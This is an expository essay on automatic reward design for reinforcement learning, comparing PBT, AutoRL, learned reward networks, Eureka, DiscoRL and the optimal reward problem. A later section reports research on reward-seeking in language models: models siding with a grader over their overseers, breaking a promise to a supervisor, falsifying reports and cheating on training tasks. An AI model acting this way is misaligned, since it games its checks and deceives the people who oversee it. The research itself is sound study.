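PBT changes the reward weights of agents while they learn. Other methods train a fresh agent for every set of weights, train a network to produce the rewards, have a language model write the reward as a program, or learn the whole rule that improves an agent. They differ in what they search, how they judge a candidate, how much computing they need and how much of the result a person can read.

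Researchers have seldom tested these methods side by side. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes "a severe lack of comparison" among methods that learn reinforcement-learning algorithms. The main studies of automatic reward design each use their own tasks and baselines, so their published gains do not show which method is best.

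### A full training run for every candidate

The simplest method is to choose a set of reward weights, train an agent with them from scratch, measure how well it does the real task, and then try another set. *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (Chiang, Faust and colleagues, 2018) used this method for a wheeled robot that detects obstacles with a laser scanner. In one task the robot had to reach a nearby goal, and each reward was scored by how often the trained agent got there. In the other the robot had to follow a path, and the score was the share of waypoints it reached.

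The search ran 1,000 trials, 100 at a time. It chose the first 100 sets of weights at random and later ones with an evolutionary algorithm that used the results so far. Each trial trained an agent for 5 million steps and took about 12 hours. A second search kept the best reward and tuned the sizes of the network's layers. Chiang and colleagues report that training took 12 days.

After both searches, the agents scored 0.90 on reaching goals, compared with 0.54 for a hand-tuned agent, and 0.56 on following paths, compared with 0.26. These gains reflect both the new reward and the new network. The gains were smaller in three buildings that the agents had not seen in training. There, the agents had a success rate of 89 percent for reaching goals, compared with 86.5 percent for the hand-tuned agent, and 98.7 percent for following paths, compared with 88.3 percent. The hand-tuned robot kept switching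 between forward and reverse, so it spun along its route and often moved in a direction its scanner did not cover.

*Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) applied the method to four simulated movement tasks. The search could change three or four weights: those on a reward for speed or height, penalties for effort and hard impacts, and a bonus for staying alive. It scored the trained agents by the distance they travelled or, in a task where a humanoid had to get up from the floor, by the height they reached. Few agents reached standing height, so a score that counted only those successes would have been too sparse even for the search.

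Each search trained up to 1,000 agents, again 100 at a time. This version chose new weights using a statistical model fitted to the earlier results, rather than by mutating copies of good rewards as the paper's title might suggest. It was compared with a search that kept the standard reward and tuned learning rates, discount factors and similar settings instead. Searching over rewards did better on all four tasks with a learning algorithm called SAC, and on two with another called PPO. The largest gain, 489 percent, was for a humanoid trained with SAC, which travelled almost six times as far. In the getting-up task, however, the best of the agents selected for height only rose to a crouch.

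This method makes it easier to tell what a reward contributed than PBT does. Every agent starts from scratch and keeps the same reward weights throughout, so its score reflects those weights and the luck of one training run. Another researcher can check the result by training a new agent with the same weights. But with 1,000 trials in batches of 100, the search takes about ten times as long as a single run, and it cannot find a schedule in which a weight starts high and falls later.

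The result is a short list of numbers that is easy to read but can mislead if the collision weights are considered alone. In the goal-reaching task, the robot receives a penalty of 0.446 for each time step and 0.120 for a collision, about a quarter as much. In the path-following task, the penalty is 0.0351 for each step and 34.158 for a collision, nearly twice the total step penalty for a full 100-second attempt. The goal-reaching robot has other incentives to avoid collisions, because its reward also increases with its distance from the nearest obstacle, and a crash may prevent it from earning the 16.081 for reaching the goal.

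The weights can also vary with the learning algorithm. When Faust and colleagues searched for rewards to make the humanoid travel far, the weight on hard impacts was 0.37 times the weight on speed with SAC and 4.3 times with PPO. The two algorithms may need different rewards, or many combinations of weights may work about equally well. We can't tell which from the one set of weights published for each algorithm, but in either case the weights don't measure how much impacts matter for walking.

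### Gradients through the policy update

A search that needs a training run for every candidate can handle a few weights, but not the thousands of parameters in a neural network. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) instead uses gradients to train a reward network while a single agent learns. For Atari games, the network receives recent screen images and gives each possible action an internal reward between −1 and 1.

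Let θ be the parameters of the policy and η those of the reward network. J_outer is the expected return from the game's own score, and J_inner is the expected return from the score plus λ times the internal reward. The method first updates the policy in the usual way, with step size α:

θ′ = θ + α ∇_θ J_inner

It then works out how a change in the reward network would have affected the game score through that update:

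∇_η J_outer = ∇_θ′ J_outer × ∇_η θ′

The symbol ∇ stands for a gradient, the direction and rate of the steepest increase. The first factor on the right gives the effect of the new policy parameters on the score. The second gives the effect of the reward network on those parameters, and the computer can calculate it because the policy update is itself a formula that contains the internal rewards. For an action a_t taken in state s_t,

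∇_η θ′ = αλ [∇_η r_t + γ ∇_η r_t+1 + γ² ∇_η r_t+2 + …] ∇_θ log π(a_t | s_t),

where r_t is the internal reward at step t. The last term is the change in the policy that makes the action more likely. The larger the internal rewards that follow the action, the further the update moves in that direction.

In a made-up example, the policy has one parameter, θ, and the internal reward has one, η. The agent chooses action A with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ) and otherwise chooses B. A scores one point in the game and B scores nothing. The agent trains only on the internal reward, which is η for A and 0 for B. If θ starts at 0, both actions are equally likely, and an update with α = 1 adds 0.25 to θ for each unit of η. Near θ = 0, each unit of θ adds about 0.25 to the expected score. The product of these two rates, 0.0625, is positive, so the method raises η. If B scored the point instead, the product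 would be −0.0625 and the method would lower η.

The outer loop thus computes a direction in which to change every parameter of the reward network at each update, whereas PBT has to try a mutation and wait for the result. The drawback is that the method evaluates a reward by the next policy update alone, while a Capture the Flag agent plays 1,000 games after a mutation before it can mutate again. In the basic version above, the reward network also learns nothing from an episode without any score, because the first factor is then zero. Zheng and colleagues tested delays of up to 40 steps between an action and its reward, far shorter than the 4,500 steps of a Capture the Flag match.

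Agents with a learned reward beat ordinary agents on all 15 Atari games, by more than ten percent on nine. The comparison favours the new method, because Zheng and colleagues tried six values of λ and four of another setting and plotted the best results, but left the ordinary agents at their default settings. Their experiments with simulated robots are more convincing, because they did not tune the method separately for each body. In these experiments, the agents received the real reward only once every 20 steps. Over ten runs, the learned reward improved results on four of the five bodies and worsened them on the fifth.

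In a further test, the policy trained only on the internal reward, so the real reward affected the policy only through the reward network. The policy did about as well as with both rewards on three of the five bodies, worse on one and better on another.

Finding out what such a network rewards is much harder than reading a list of weights. Zheng and colleagues recorded the network's output over 100,000 steps of play and plotted the average and spread for each action. The rewards for most actions varied a good deal, so the network had learned more than a fixed preference for certain actions. The plots do not show which features of the game caused this variation.

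### Rewards that depend on the agent's past

*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) extended the method so that one reward network could serve many agents. Each new agent starts with a random policy and learns over a "lifetime" of many episodes. The reward network is trained to maximise the real reward an agent collects over that whole lifetime, including the early episodes when it performs poorly. Calculating gradients through thousands of policy updates would take too much computing, so the method calculates them through only a limited number and uses another network to estimate the reward from the rest of the lifetime.

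The reward network has a memory of everything the agent has done in its lifetime, so it can reward the same event differently at different times. In one small grid world, a goal lies hidden in the same place throughout a lifetime. The network rewards the agent for visiting new places until it finds the goal, and then for going straight back to it. In another grid world, two objects swap values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the network starts penalising the agent for choosing the object that is still worth more. This makes the agent's choices more random and helps it adapt after the swap.

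That penalty would look like a mistake to anyone who examined the reward at that moment without knowing about the swap. No fixed table of events could represent this reward. The researchers interpreted it by feeding in chosen sequences of actions and adding up the rewards for each. This method covers only the sequences someone thinks to try.

The learned rewards also worked for new agents whose left-right and up-down controls were reversed, and for agents that used a different learning algorithm from those used to develop the rewards. Two methods that transfer a trained policy performed poorly with the reversed controls, although one of them outperformed the learned reward when nothing changed. A reward can therefore store knowledge of what to achieve separately from how to achieve it, at least in small grid worlds. PBT experiments that copy the policy and the reward weights together do not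 test this.

### Language models that write reward code

A reward function written as a program can express far more than a list of weights, and people can still inspect it. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives the language model GPT-4 a description of a task and the simulated environment's source code, and asks it to write a reward function. The system trains a policy with each program and measures the policy's success at the task. It then gives GPT-4 the best program and a record of how each part of the reward changed during training, and asks for improved versions. One search produces 16 programs in each of five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches, or 400 programs, per task.

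The Eureka paper compares its rewards with reward functions that experts had written for 29 simulated robot tasks. The researchers trained five policies on each final reward, using learning settings that suited the experts' rewards. According to the summary, Eureka's rewards outperformed the experts' on 83 percent of the tasks, but that figure includes ties. In the detailed results, Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine tasks in one group and on 15 of 20 in the other, or 24 of 29 in total.

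Revision helped, as two rounds of 16 programs gave better rewards than 32 first attempts. When GPT-4 received only the task scores from different points in training, without the record of the reward's separate parts, average performance on the first group fell by 28.6 percent. Like a task score, a win rate can show that a reward worked badly but not which part was at fault. PBT makes up for this by trying many random changes.

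Starting Eureka from the experts' rewards gave better results than either the experts' rewards or Eureka alone on all the tasks tested. Ma and colleagues suggest that people know which quantities matter but are less skilled at turning them into a reward. If so, it makes sense for people to list the events and for a search to set their weights, as in Capture the Flag.

Even readable reward code has to be read carefully. The paper prints successive versions of a reward for training a robot hand to turn an object. The first version gave more reward when the nearest fingertip was further from the object, and a later one corrected this. The last version adds a term called "angular velocity penalty" for speeds above 0.5. The name suggests that the penalty grows with speed, but it shrinks. Before weighting, it is about 0.61 at a speed of 0.6, 0.08 at a speed of 1 and almost nothing at 2. The hand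 may have learned well anyway, but someone who relied on the name would have misunderstood the reward.

People can also judge the behaviour directly. Ma and colleagues taught a simulated humanoid to run by describing what was wrong with its gait and letting GPT-4 revise the reward. In a test with 20 people, a large majority preferred this humanoid to a faster one whose reward came from the automatic search. *REvolve* (2024) uses people's feedback to calculate the fitness of reward programs for self-driving cars, while GPT-4 mutates and combines the programs.

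Later work tries to avoid a full training run for every program. *EvoNav*, the 2026 system for robot navigation, first filters its candidates with analytical rules that require no training. It then tests the remaining candidates with a substitute model that takes less compute, and trains complete policies only in the last stage. How well this approach works depends on how well the early tests predict the results of full training, because EvoNav never trains a complete policy with a reward that fails them.

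### Learning the update rule itself

More ambitious methods keep the game's reward and learn the rule by which the agent learns from it. In most reinforcement learning, people write the rule that turns experience into changes to the network. A typical rule trains the agent to predict its future reward and makes actions more likely when they turn out better than predicted. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) describes a method that learns both what the agent should predict and how it should use the predictions. The method learned its rule entirely in toy environments, but the rule also achieved what the researchers call "non-trivial performance" on Atari games.

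Junhyuk Oh, Gregory Farquhar and colleagues at DeepMind published a much larger version, DiscoRL, in *Nature* in 2025. A second network replaces the hand-written rule and produces targets for the agent's policy and predictions. Training then moves the agent's outputs towards those targets. Some of the predictions have no meaning fixed in advance. The outer loop adjusts the second network so that agents trained with it earn more of the real reward. According to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), the resulting rule can match or surpass hand-designed ones on three sets of single-agent games, but the same paper points out that in a team, each agent's learning changes the situation its partner has to learn from.

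Such a rule can have the effect of a shaping reward without containing one. For example, it could make an action more likely long before the agent receives any points, without assigning the action a value. Google DeepMind's *disco rl* page bases its description of what the predictions mean on later analysis, which found that they anticipate large rewards and how random the agent's future choices will be.

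The search requires many steps of play. *GREMLIN* (2026), a smaller project that follows the same procedure, estimates that DiscoRL took about 34.2 billion steps to find its best rule from 57 Atari games. GREMLIN used 224.8 million, with agents that receive short lists of numbers instead of images. By comparison, training 30 Capture the Flag agents for 450,000 matches each, at 4,500 steps per match, took about 61 billion steps. That training also produced the finished players, while a discovered rule still has to be used to train new agents but can be reused on other games.

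### From readable numbers to a network

The table lists the rewards from the easiest to read to the hardest. The amounts of computing are only roughly comparable, because a step takes far longer to simulate in some environments than in others.

| Method | What the search changes | How it judges a candidate | Computing | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBT in Capture the Flag | 13 reward weights, along with networks and other settings | Elo rating from matches | 30 agents, about 61 billion steps | 13 numbers, which change during training |
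| AutoRL for the humanoid, by Faust and colleagues | 4 reward weights | distance travelled after a full training run | up to 1,000 agents, 2 billion steps with SAC | 4 numbers, fixed throughout training |
| Eureka, by Ma and colleagues | a reward program | task score after a full training run | 400 programs per task | code with named parts |
| Reward network for Atari, by Zheng and colleagues | the network's parameters | game score after the next policy update | 50 million steps per run, plus runs to choose settings | only the rewards it gives in recorded play |
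| DiscoRL | a network that replaces the learning rule | real reward earned by the agents it trains | about 34.2 billion steps | no separate learned reward, only patterns in the predictions |

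## The human goal, the fitness measure, the evolved reward and the learned behaviour

Reading the thirteen reward weights of a Capture the Flag agent isn't enough to tell what the agent is for or what it has learned to do. Those questions involve four separate things that people all call the "objective": the human goal, the fitness measure, the evolved reward and the learned behaviour.

| | In Capture the Flag | Where it comes from |
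|---|---|---|
| Human goal | agents that play well, with and against people | the researchers |
| Fitness | Elo rating from matches within the population | the researchers |
| Evolved reward | a table of thirteen weights | people chose the events and signs, and the search set the sizes |
| Learned behaviour | whatever the policy does in a match | reinforcement learning on the evolved reward |

Neighbouring rows do not always match. For example, the predictable routes that two professional testers later exploited hardly lowered the Elo ratings. In the invented example of the chaser and the attacker, a tag weight of 1.44 gave more reward to the style of play that lost matches. As an example of a mismatch between reward and behaviour, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that earned reward for collecting a coin but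 learned to run to the right through the level. In training the coin always lay at the right-hand end, so both habits earned the same reward.

### The optimal reward problem

The idea that evolution could supply an agent's goals is much older than PBT. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback. Their simulated organisms inherited an "evaluation network" that rated how good a situation was, and each organism learned from these ratings during its life. Learning and evolution together were more successful than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation.

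Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a general definition. They separated the reward that an agent learns from and the fitness by which someone, or natural selection, judges its life. The best reward is then the one whose learner achieves the highest fitness. In a longer article, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, wrote this as a formula. With slightly different letters, it is

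r* = arg max_{r ∈ R} E_{M ~ P} E_{h ~ ⟨A(r), M⟩} [ F(h) ].

A is the learner, including its algorithm and settings, and R is the set of rewards the search may consider. M is an environment drawn from a distribution P. The history h is everything that happens while A learns in M from the reward r, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. E stands for an average, and "arg max" gives the reward with the highest average fitness.

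Because F scores the whole history, early mistakes lower the score, and a reward that helps the agent learn a skill quickly scores higher than one that leads it to the same skill slowly. The formula also includes the learner A, so a reward can be best for one learner and poor for another. If R includes a reward based only on fitness, the best reward in R cannot do worse than that one and may do better.

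### An agent that needs water in order to eat

Singh and colleagues tested the definition on a six-by-six grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Food is always available in one corner and water in another, and the corners differ from one environment to the next. When an agent eats, it stops being hungry for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at every step.

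The reward could depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 ways of assigning numbers between −1 and 1 to the four combinations. For each one, they let new agents learn from scratch over lifetimes of 75,000 steps and averaged their fitness. This was the best reward:

| Agent's state | Fitness gained | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
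| hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

Many rewards led to more eating than the best reward based only on hunger. All of them gave a hungry agent less reward when it was thirsty than when it was not. The ideal difference was 0.04, and only a narrow range of values around it helped. Other rewards kept agents free of thirst far more of the time, but they rewarded this so heavily that the agents ate too rarely.

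Agents that received zero reward for everything except eating did very badly. Singh and colleagues suggest that these agents explored too little. The agents began with value estimates close to zero for every action. If an ordinary hungry step gives a small negative reward, the actions an agent has tried soon look worse than the ones it hasn't, so it tries new ones. A reward that is never negative doesn't have this effect.

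The winning table also gives a fed agent a reward of 1.0 when it is thirsty and 0.5 when it isn't. The agent cannot seek out the higher reward, because eating fails when it is thirsty. It can only become thirsty by chance just after a meal, which happens after about one meal in ten. The 1.0 therefore raises the average reward for a meal from 0.5 to about 0.55 and has little other effect.

In a second experiment, an agent had to open one of two boxes and eat at once, before the food escaped. The experiment had two conditions, with the same fitness measure and the same kind of learner but different best reward functions. When food was present throughout the agent's life, the best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 for a half-open box. When food appeared only after 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, the best reward function gave −0.01 for a half-open box and −0.05 for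 other hungry states. Agents with this second reward function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, which did not increase their fitness, and were ready to eat when the food arrived.

### Rewards that make up for a learner's limits

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that a designer should often give an agent a different goal from the designer's own because real agents can't plan, remember or learn perfectly. A perfect learner wouldn't need a different goal.

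Their simulated bird looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. Whenever it eats one, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible, but its internal reward is

r = β_E × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β_c × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. The second part rewards it for doing things it hasn't done recently. A search chose the two weights, β_E and β_c.

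In the first test, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Reaching food sometimes took eight steps of planning, and for a bird that could plan that far, the designer's own reward was already optimal. A bird that could not plan ahead at all moved at random whatever its reward was. At depths in between, the reward for novelty helped, and at some depths it helped at least as much as planning two more steps ahead.

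In the second test, the bird could plan as far ahead as it needed to, but it couldn't see a worm until it reached the worm's square, and it didn't keep track of where it had already looked.

| Agent | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Designer's own reward | 1 | 0 | 0.009 |
| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 74.5 |
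| Planner that remembers where it has looked | – | – | 115.3 |

When the bird was rewarded only for eating, it found less than one worm in 100,000 steps, far fewer than it would have found by wandering at random. The best reward weighted novelty almost seven times as heavily as eating, although the designer cared only about eating. The large weight on novelty made up for the bird's lack of memory.

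Evolved weights in larger games may similarly compensate for discounting. Suppose a capture is worth 6 points and comes ten seconds after an agent picks up the flag. At fifteen steps a second and a discount factor of 0.99, the capture is worth only 1.3 points at the moment of the pick-up, and an extra reward of 4.7 for the pick-up would make up the difference. With a discount factor of 0.999, the capture would be worth 5.2 points and the extra reward would be only 0.8. The pick-up is equally valuable to the team in both cases, so the larger weight reflects the learner's shorter horizon.

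Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's. If so, the best reward should move closer to the designer's goal as agents improve. The falling weight on running at the ball in the football players' reward fits this pattern, but it could have other explanations. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) replaced the exhaustive search with a faster method, which adjusts the reward by gradient ascent while the agent learns. Zheng and colleagues later extended this approach to reward networks.

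### Whose success counts

These experiments had one agent, so the reward could serve only that agent's fitness. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2018), Wang, Hughes and colleagues used PBT in two games where an individual's interests conflict with the group's. In both games, five players spend 1,000 steps collecting apples worth 1 point each. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some players leave the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which gives them no points. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so a group that picks too fast destroys its own food. Players can also fine each other 50 points, but lose 1 point themselves each time they do.

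In a made-up example, a player gives up 10 apples to clean, and the cleaning lets each of the five players, including the cleaner, collect 4 more. The group gains 10 apples overall, but the cleaner loses 6. If fitness is the number of apples an agent collects itself and partners are random, selection works against any reward that leads to cleaning. But if all five players clean, each of them gains 5 × 4 − 10 = 10 apples.

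Wang and colleagues trained populations of 50 agents. Each agent learned from its own points plus an evolved reward from a very small network:

u = v₁ max(0, w₁·f + b₁) + v₂ max(0, w₂·f + b₂).

Here f lists the recent rewards of all five players, with older rewards fading by 2.5 percent per step. The search could change all fourteen numbers in w, b and v. Unlike in Capture the Flag, a weight could change sign, because a mutation added or subtracted 0.1 instead of multiplying the weight. A reward for another player's success could therefore become a penalty.

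The researchers varied how they chose agents' partners and how they selected the reward networks. To match similar agents, they ranked the population by cooperativeness, measured in Cleanup by the time an agent had recently spent cleaning. The paper gives exact scores only for the baseline in the first row and shows the other results as curves.

| Partners | Evolved reward | Fitness of the reward | Result |
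|---|---|---|---|
| Random | none | – | 0 in Cleanup, 400 in Harvest |
| Random | one per agent | the agent's own points | no better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Similarly cooperative | none | – | same as the baseline |
| Similarly cooperative | one per agent | the agent's own points | very high in both games |
| Random | one shared by all five players | the group's total points | about as high |

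A group scores 400 in Harvest when everyone picks apples as fast as possible. The evolved rewards in the last row did about as well as a hand-designed reward based on dislike of inequality.

In the last row, the policies still competed on their own points, but the reward networks evolved in a separate population and competed on the group's total. All five players also used the same reward, and the experiments don't show whether sharing the reward or selecting it by the group's total would have been enough alone. In the fourth row, the fitness was selfish, but people influenced the training through the matchmaking, because they had already decided what counted as cooperative and grouped the agents accordingly.

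The evolved reward networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, one of the two final weights, v₁ and v₂, fell close to zero, and Wang and colleagues conclude that agents only needed to find other players' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, both weights were large and had opposite signs, perhaps because agents also had to avoid encouraging too much picking. Agents in Cleanup could evolve to ignore the group or to work for it, depending on the rule for counting points or choosing partners, and neither rule is part of the reward network. This conflict between individual and group interests did not arise in the Capture the Flag search, because teammates win or lose together.

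### Who sets the objective?

One view is that people set the objective when they choose the fitness measure, and that reward weights are, as Wang and colleagues suggest in a footnote, "simply another set of optimization hyperparameters". A learning rate also affects what an agent does, but nobody calls it a goal. In the optimal reward problem, the search maximises only F, and a reward has no merit except the fitness it produces. The best reward for the hungry agent includes a reward for water only because water allows the agent to eat. If people changed F, the search would favour different rewards, so their choice of F seems to be the one that matters.

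On the opposing view, the search sets part of the objective, because the inner loop never trains the policy on fitness. The result of the match isn't one of the thirteen events in the Capture the Flag table, and every policy update is meant to increase the internal reward, whether or not that helps the team win. Changing the reward weights can also change which policy is best, whereas changing the learning rate affects how quickly and reliably training approaches the best policy. Sorg and colleagues accordingly distinguish the agent's goals from the designer's.

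The two views are easiest to compare when reward and success conflict. The hungry agents with too strong an incentive to drink kept drinking instead of eating. They learned to follow their reward, as the second view predicts, but the search gave those rewards low scores and did not select them, as the first view predicts. The invented chaser fits both views in the same way.

The first view is less useful once selection stops. Suppose the bird with the best reward from the second test is moved to a world where one square always has food. Eating at every step earns 0.147 per step, with nothing for novelty because the bird keeps repeating the same action. Pacing between two empty squares repeats each action every second step and earns 0.989 × ½, or about 0.49 per step. If the bird goes on learning, it will keep leaving the food. A new search could find a better reward for this world, but without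 one, the bird's learning depends entirely on the old reward.

Ties are also awkward for the first view, because what an agent later learns can then depend on chance rather than on people's choices or the fitness measure. In the invented example, tag weights of 1 and 1.2 can win equally often, so which one survives may be a matter of chance. Suppose the agent continues training against new opponents who are easier to tag, and the weight above which chasing yields more reward falls from 1.33 to 1.1. An agent with a weight of 1.2 would start learning to chase, while one with a weight of 1 would not.

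The second view is therefore the better guide to what a particular agent will learn next, while the first explains why some rewards survive in a population and others don't. The search sets part of the training objective, but people choose the fitness measure, events, signs and starting values it works with.

### What a trained policy pursues

Both views concern the signal used in training, but the trained policy may pursue something else, or nothing at all. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, introduced terms for this difference. The "base objective" is the criterion used to judge a model in training. If the trained model itself searches for actions that serve some goal, that goal is its "mesa-objective". Training can adjust a model only through its behaviour, so the two objectives can differ as long as they lead to the same behaviour in training.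 PBT adds another level, because a search also produces the base objective of the inner loop.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) objects to the assumption that an agent trained on reward will come to want reward. In the kind of training he discusses, reward is a number that the training code uses to change the network. If an agent eats pizza and the code then delivers a reward, the update strengthens whatever computations led to the pizza, and this can happen without the network representing the reward. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward, for example reward without pizza over pizza without reward. He argues that training on reward does not by itself produce such an agent.

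In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and do not plan with a model of the world. Wang's agents learned this way, but Sorg's birds calculated before each move which actions would earn the most internal reward, so they were optimising reward itself. The answer to Turner's question can therefore differ between two agents that both have an automatically chosen reward.

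A reply, *Two notions of a goal*, distinguishes a goal as a success metric, which scores what an agent does, from a goal as a target state, which the agent tries to reach. If training stops before an agent is deployed, its policy may keep pursuing target states with no metric to correct it. An agent that keeps learning, as people do, pursues target states while a metric continues to correct its policy. In PBT, fitness is the success metric for selection and the evolved reward is the success metric for learning, but the policy need not have either as its target.

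Even if Turner's argument is right, some trained systems may come to pursue reward, and language models have made this easier to test. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at four points in a reinforcement-learning run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents about what the automated grader rewards and what another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers. One copy's documents said that the grader favours one coding style and the leadership another, while a second copy's documents said the reverse. If the two copies then write code differently, each following the grader's preference, their behaviour depends on what they have learned will earn reward.

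The measure compares how often the two copies use a given feature, such as double quotation marks:

Δ = logit R(grader for, other against) − logit R(grader against, other for).

R is the share of answers with the feature, and logit R is the logarithm of R/(1 − R). A positive Δ means the model sides with the grader. Averaged over 14 coding tests, Δ rose during the run for every pairing of the grader with another authority. It changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities.

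Another test put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needed that tool to complete the work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of the model | Documents claim the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents claim the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
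| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and a second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar change. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on its training tasks. It shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, cheating raised the shift only from 2 to 15 points.

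The researchers checked the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It usually identified the right authority, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The increase during the o3 run was clear on only two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the others. The measure also doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect another goal.

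Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 findings on the internal activity of two Claude models, which support the same conclusion. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of this activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. They also cite 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which training models to cheat for reward increased misaligned behaviour on unrelated prompts.

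These results support a narrow form of Turner's claim. A policy need not come to pursue reward, but in some language models, beliefs about reward do come to influence behaviour, and more strongly after more training. All these models can read and reason about graders. The Capture the Flag agents see only pixels and a few numbers, such as the last reward, and have no beliefs about a grader that researchers could rewrite, so the o3 results provide little evidence about them.

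PBT's separate fitness measure may give it an advantage over training with a single fixed grader, where a policy that pursues reward can score as well as one that pursues the intended task. With evolved rewards, a policy that pursues reward loses matches whenever reward and winning conflict, and selection can remove it. But selection also favours reward weights that agree with winning, which tends to remove the conflicts. Once reward and winning agree in all the training matches, the two kinds of policy behave alike in those matches, and neither reinforcement learning nor selection favours one over the other.

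## How the search can select the wrong rewards

Selection removes a bad reward weight only if agents trained with it score worse, by a large enough margin and early enough for a comparison to detect the difference. The fitness measure must also capture the weight's effects. Selection can still keep a harmful weight or discard a useful one.

### Weights that pay off too late

PBT is greedy. It copies the agents that are ahead now, even if others would have overtaken them later. Suppose a larger reward for returning the flag makes an agent lose more games during its first 3,000, while it learns to defend, but win more after that. If PBT compares agents every 1,000 games, it will probably replace this agent's network and reward table with another agent's before the benefit appears. A weight that brings a small immediate gain is much more likely to survive, even if it keeps the agent from learning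 something better.

In their Capture the Flag preprint, Jaderberg and colleagues list this greediness among the limitations of their method, along with the difficulty of keeping a population diverse. The same problem affects learning rates. Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) point out in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* that people who tune a learning rate by hand often keep it high for much of the run before lowering it. Lowering it early usually raises the score immediately, so PBT tends to do it too soon.

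In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) measured the damage on five simulated movement tasks by comparing PBT with random search, in which every agent keeps its initial random settings. Each method used 32 agents, and the reported score is that of the best one. In PBT, the bottom quarter of the population copied the top quarter every million steps. The table gives average scores over the middle half of seven runs. The last column shows their own method, MF-PBT, described below.

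| Task | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 50 million steps | Random search, 1 billion steps | PBT, 1 billion steps | MF-PBT, 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

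On Walker2D, PBT was well ahead of random search after 50 million steps, but over the next 950 million it gained only about 1 percent while random search more than doubled its score. After a billion steps, PBT was behind on four of the five tasks. One of its humanoid runs stopped improving after 340 million steps. Doulazmi and colleagues blame gaits such as running on one leg, which score well but are hard to abandon because almost any change to them sharply reduces the reward.

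These searches tuned the learning rate and the bonus for varied actions, but not the reward weights. The results show that frequent copying can trap a population, but they don't show how often it would select a short-sighted reward.

### Comparing agents less often

Waiting longer between comparisons can help, but poor agents then keep using computing time, and the search can make fewer changes in a run. MF-PBT is meant to avoid this trade-off. It divides the 32 agents into four groups of eight and compares the agents within each group every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million steps, depending on the group.

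The groups also exchange agents. If an agent from a slower group outperforms a weak agent in a faster one, the faster group copies the better agent's network and settings. If the better agent is from a faster group, the slower group copies only its network and combines it with the settings of its own best agent. This stops settings that help only in the short term from taking over the slower groups. Results got worse when Doulazmi and colleagues allowed settings to be copied in both directions.

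Of the four intervals tested, ordinary PBT did best with 50 million steps for the humanoid and 25 million for HalfCheetah, so no single interval was best even among similar tasks. Adding agents did not reliably help either. Ordinary PBT did worse on the humanoid with 64 agents than with 32, perhaps because a larger population finds a local optimum sooner.

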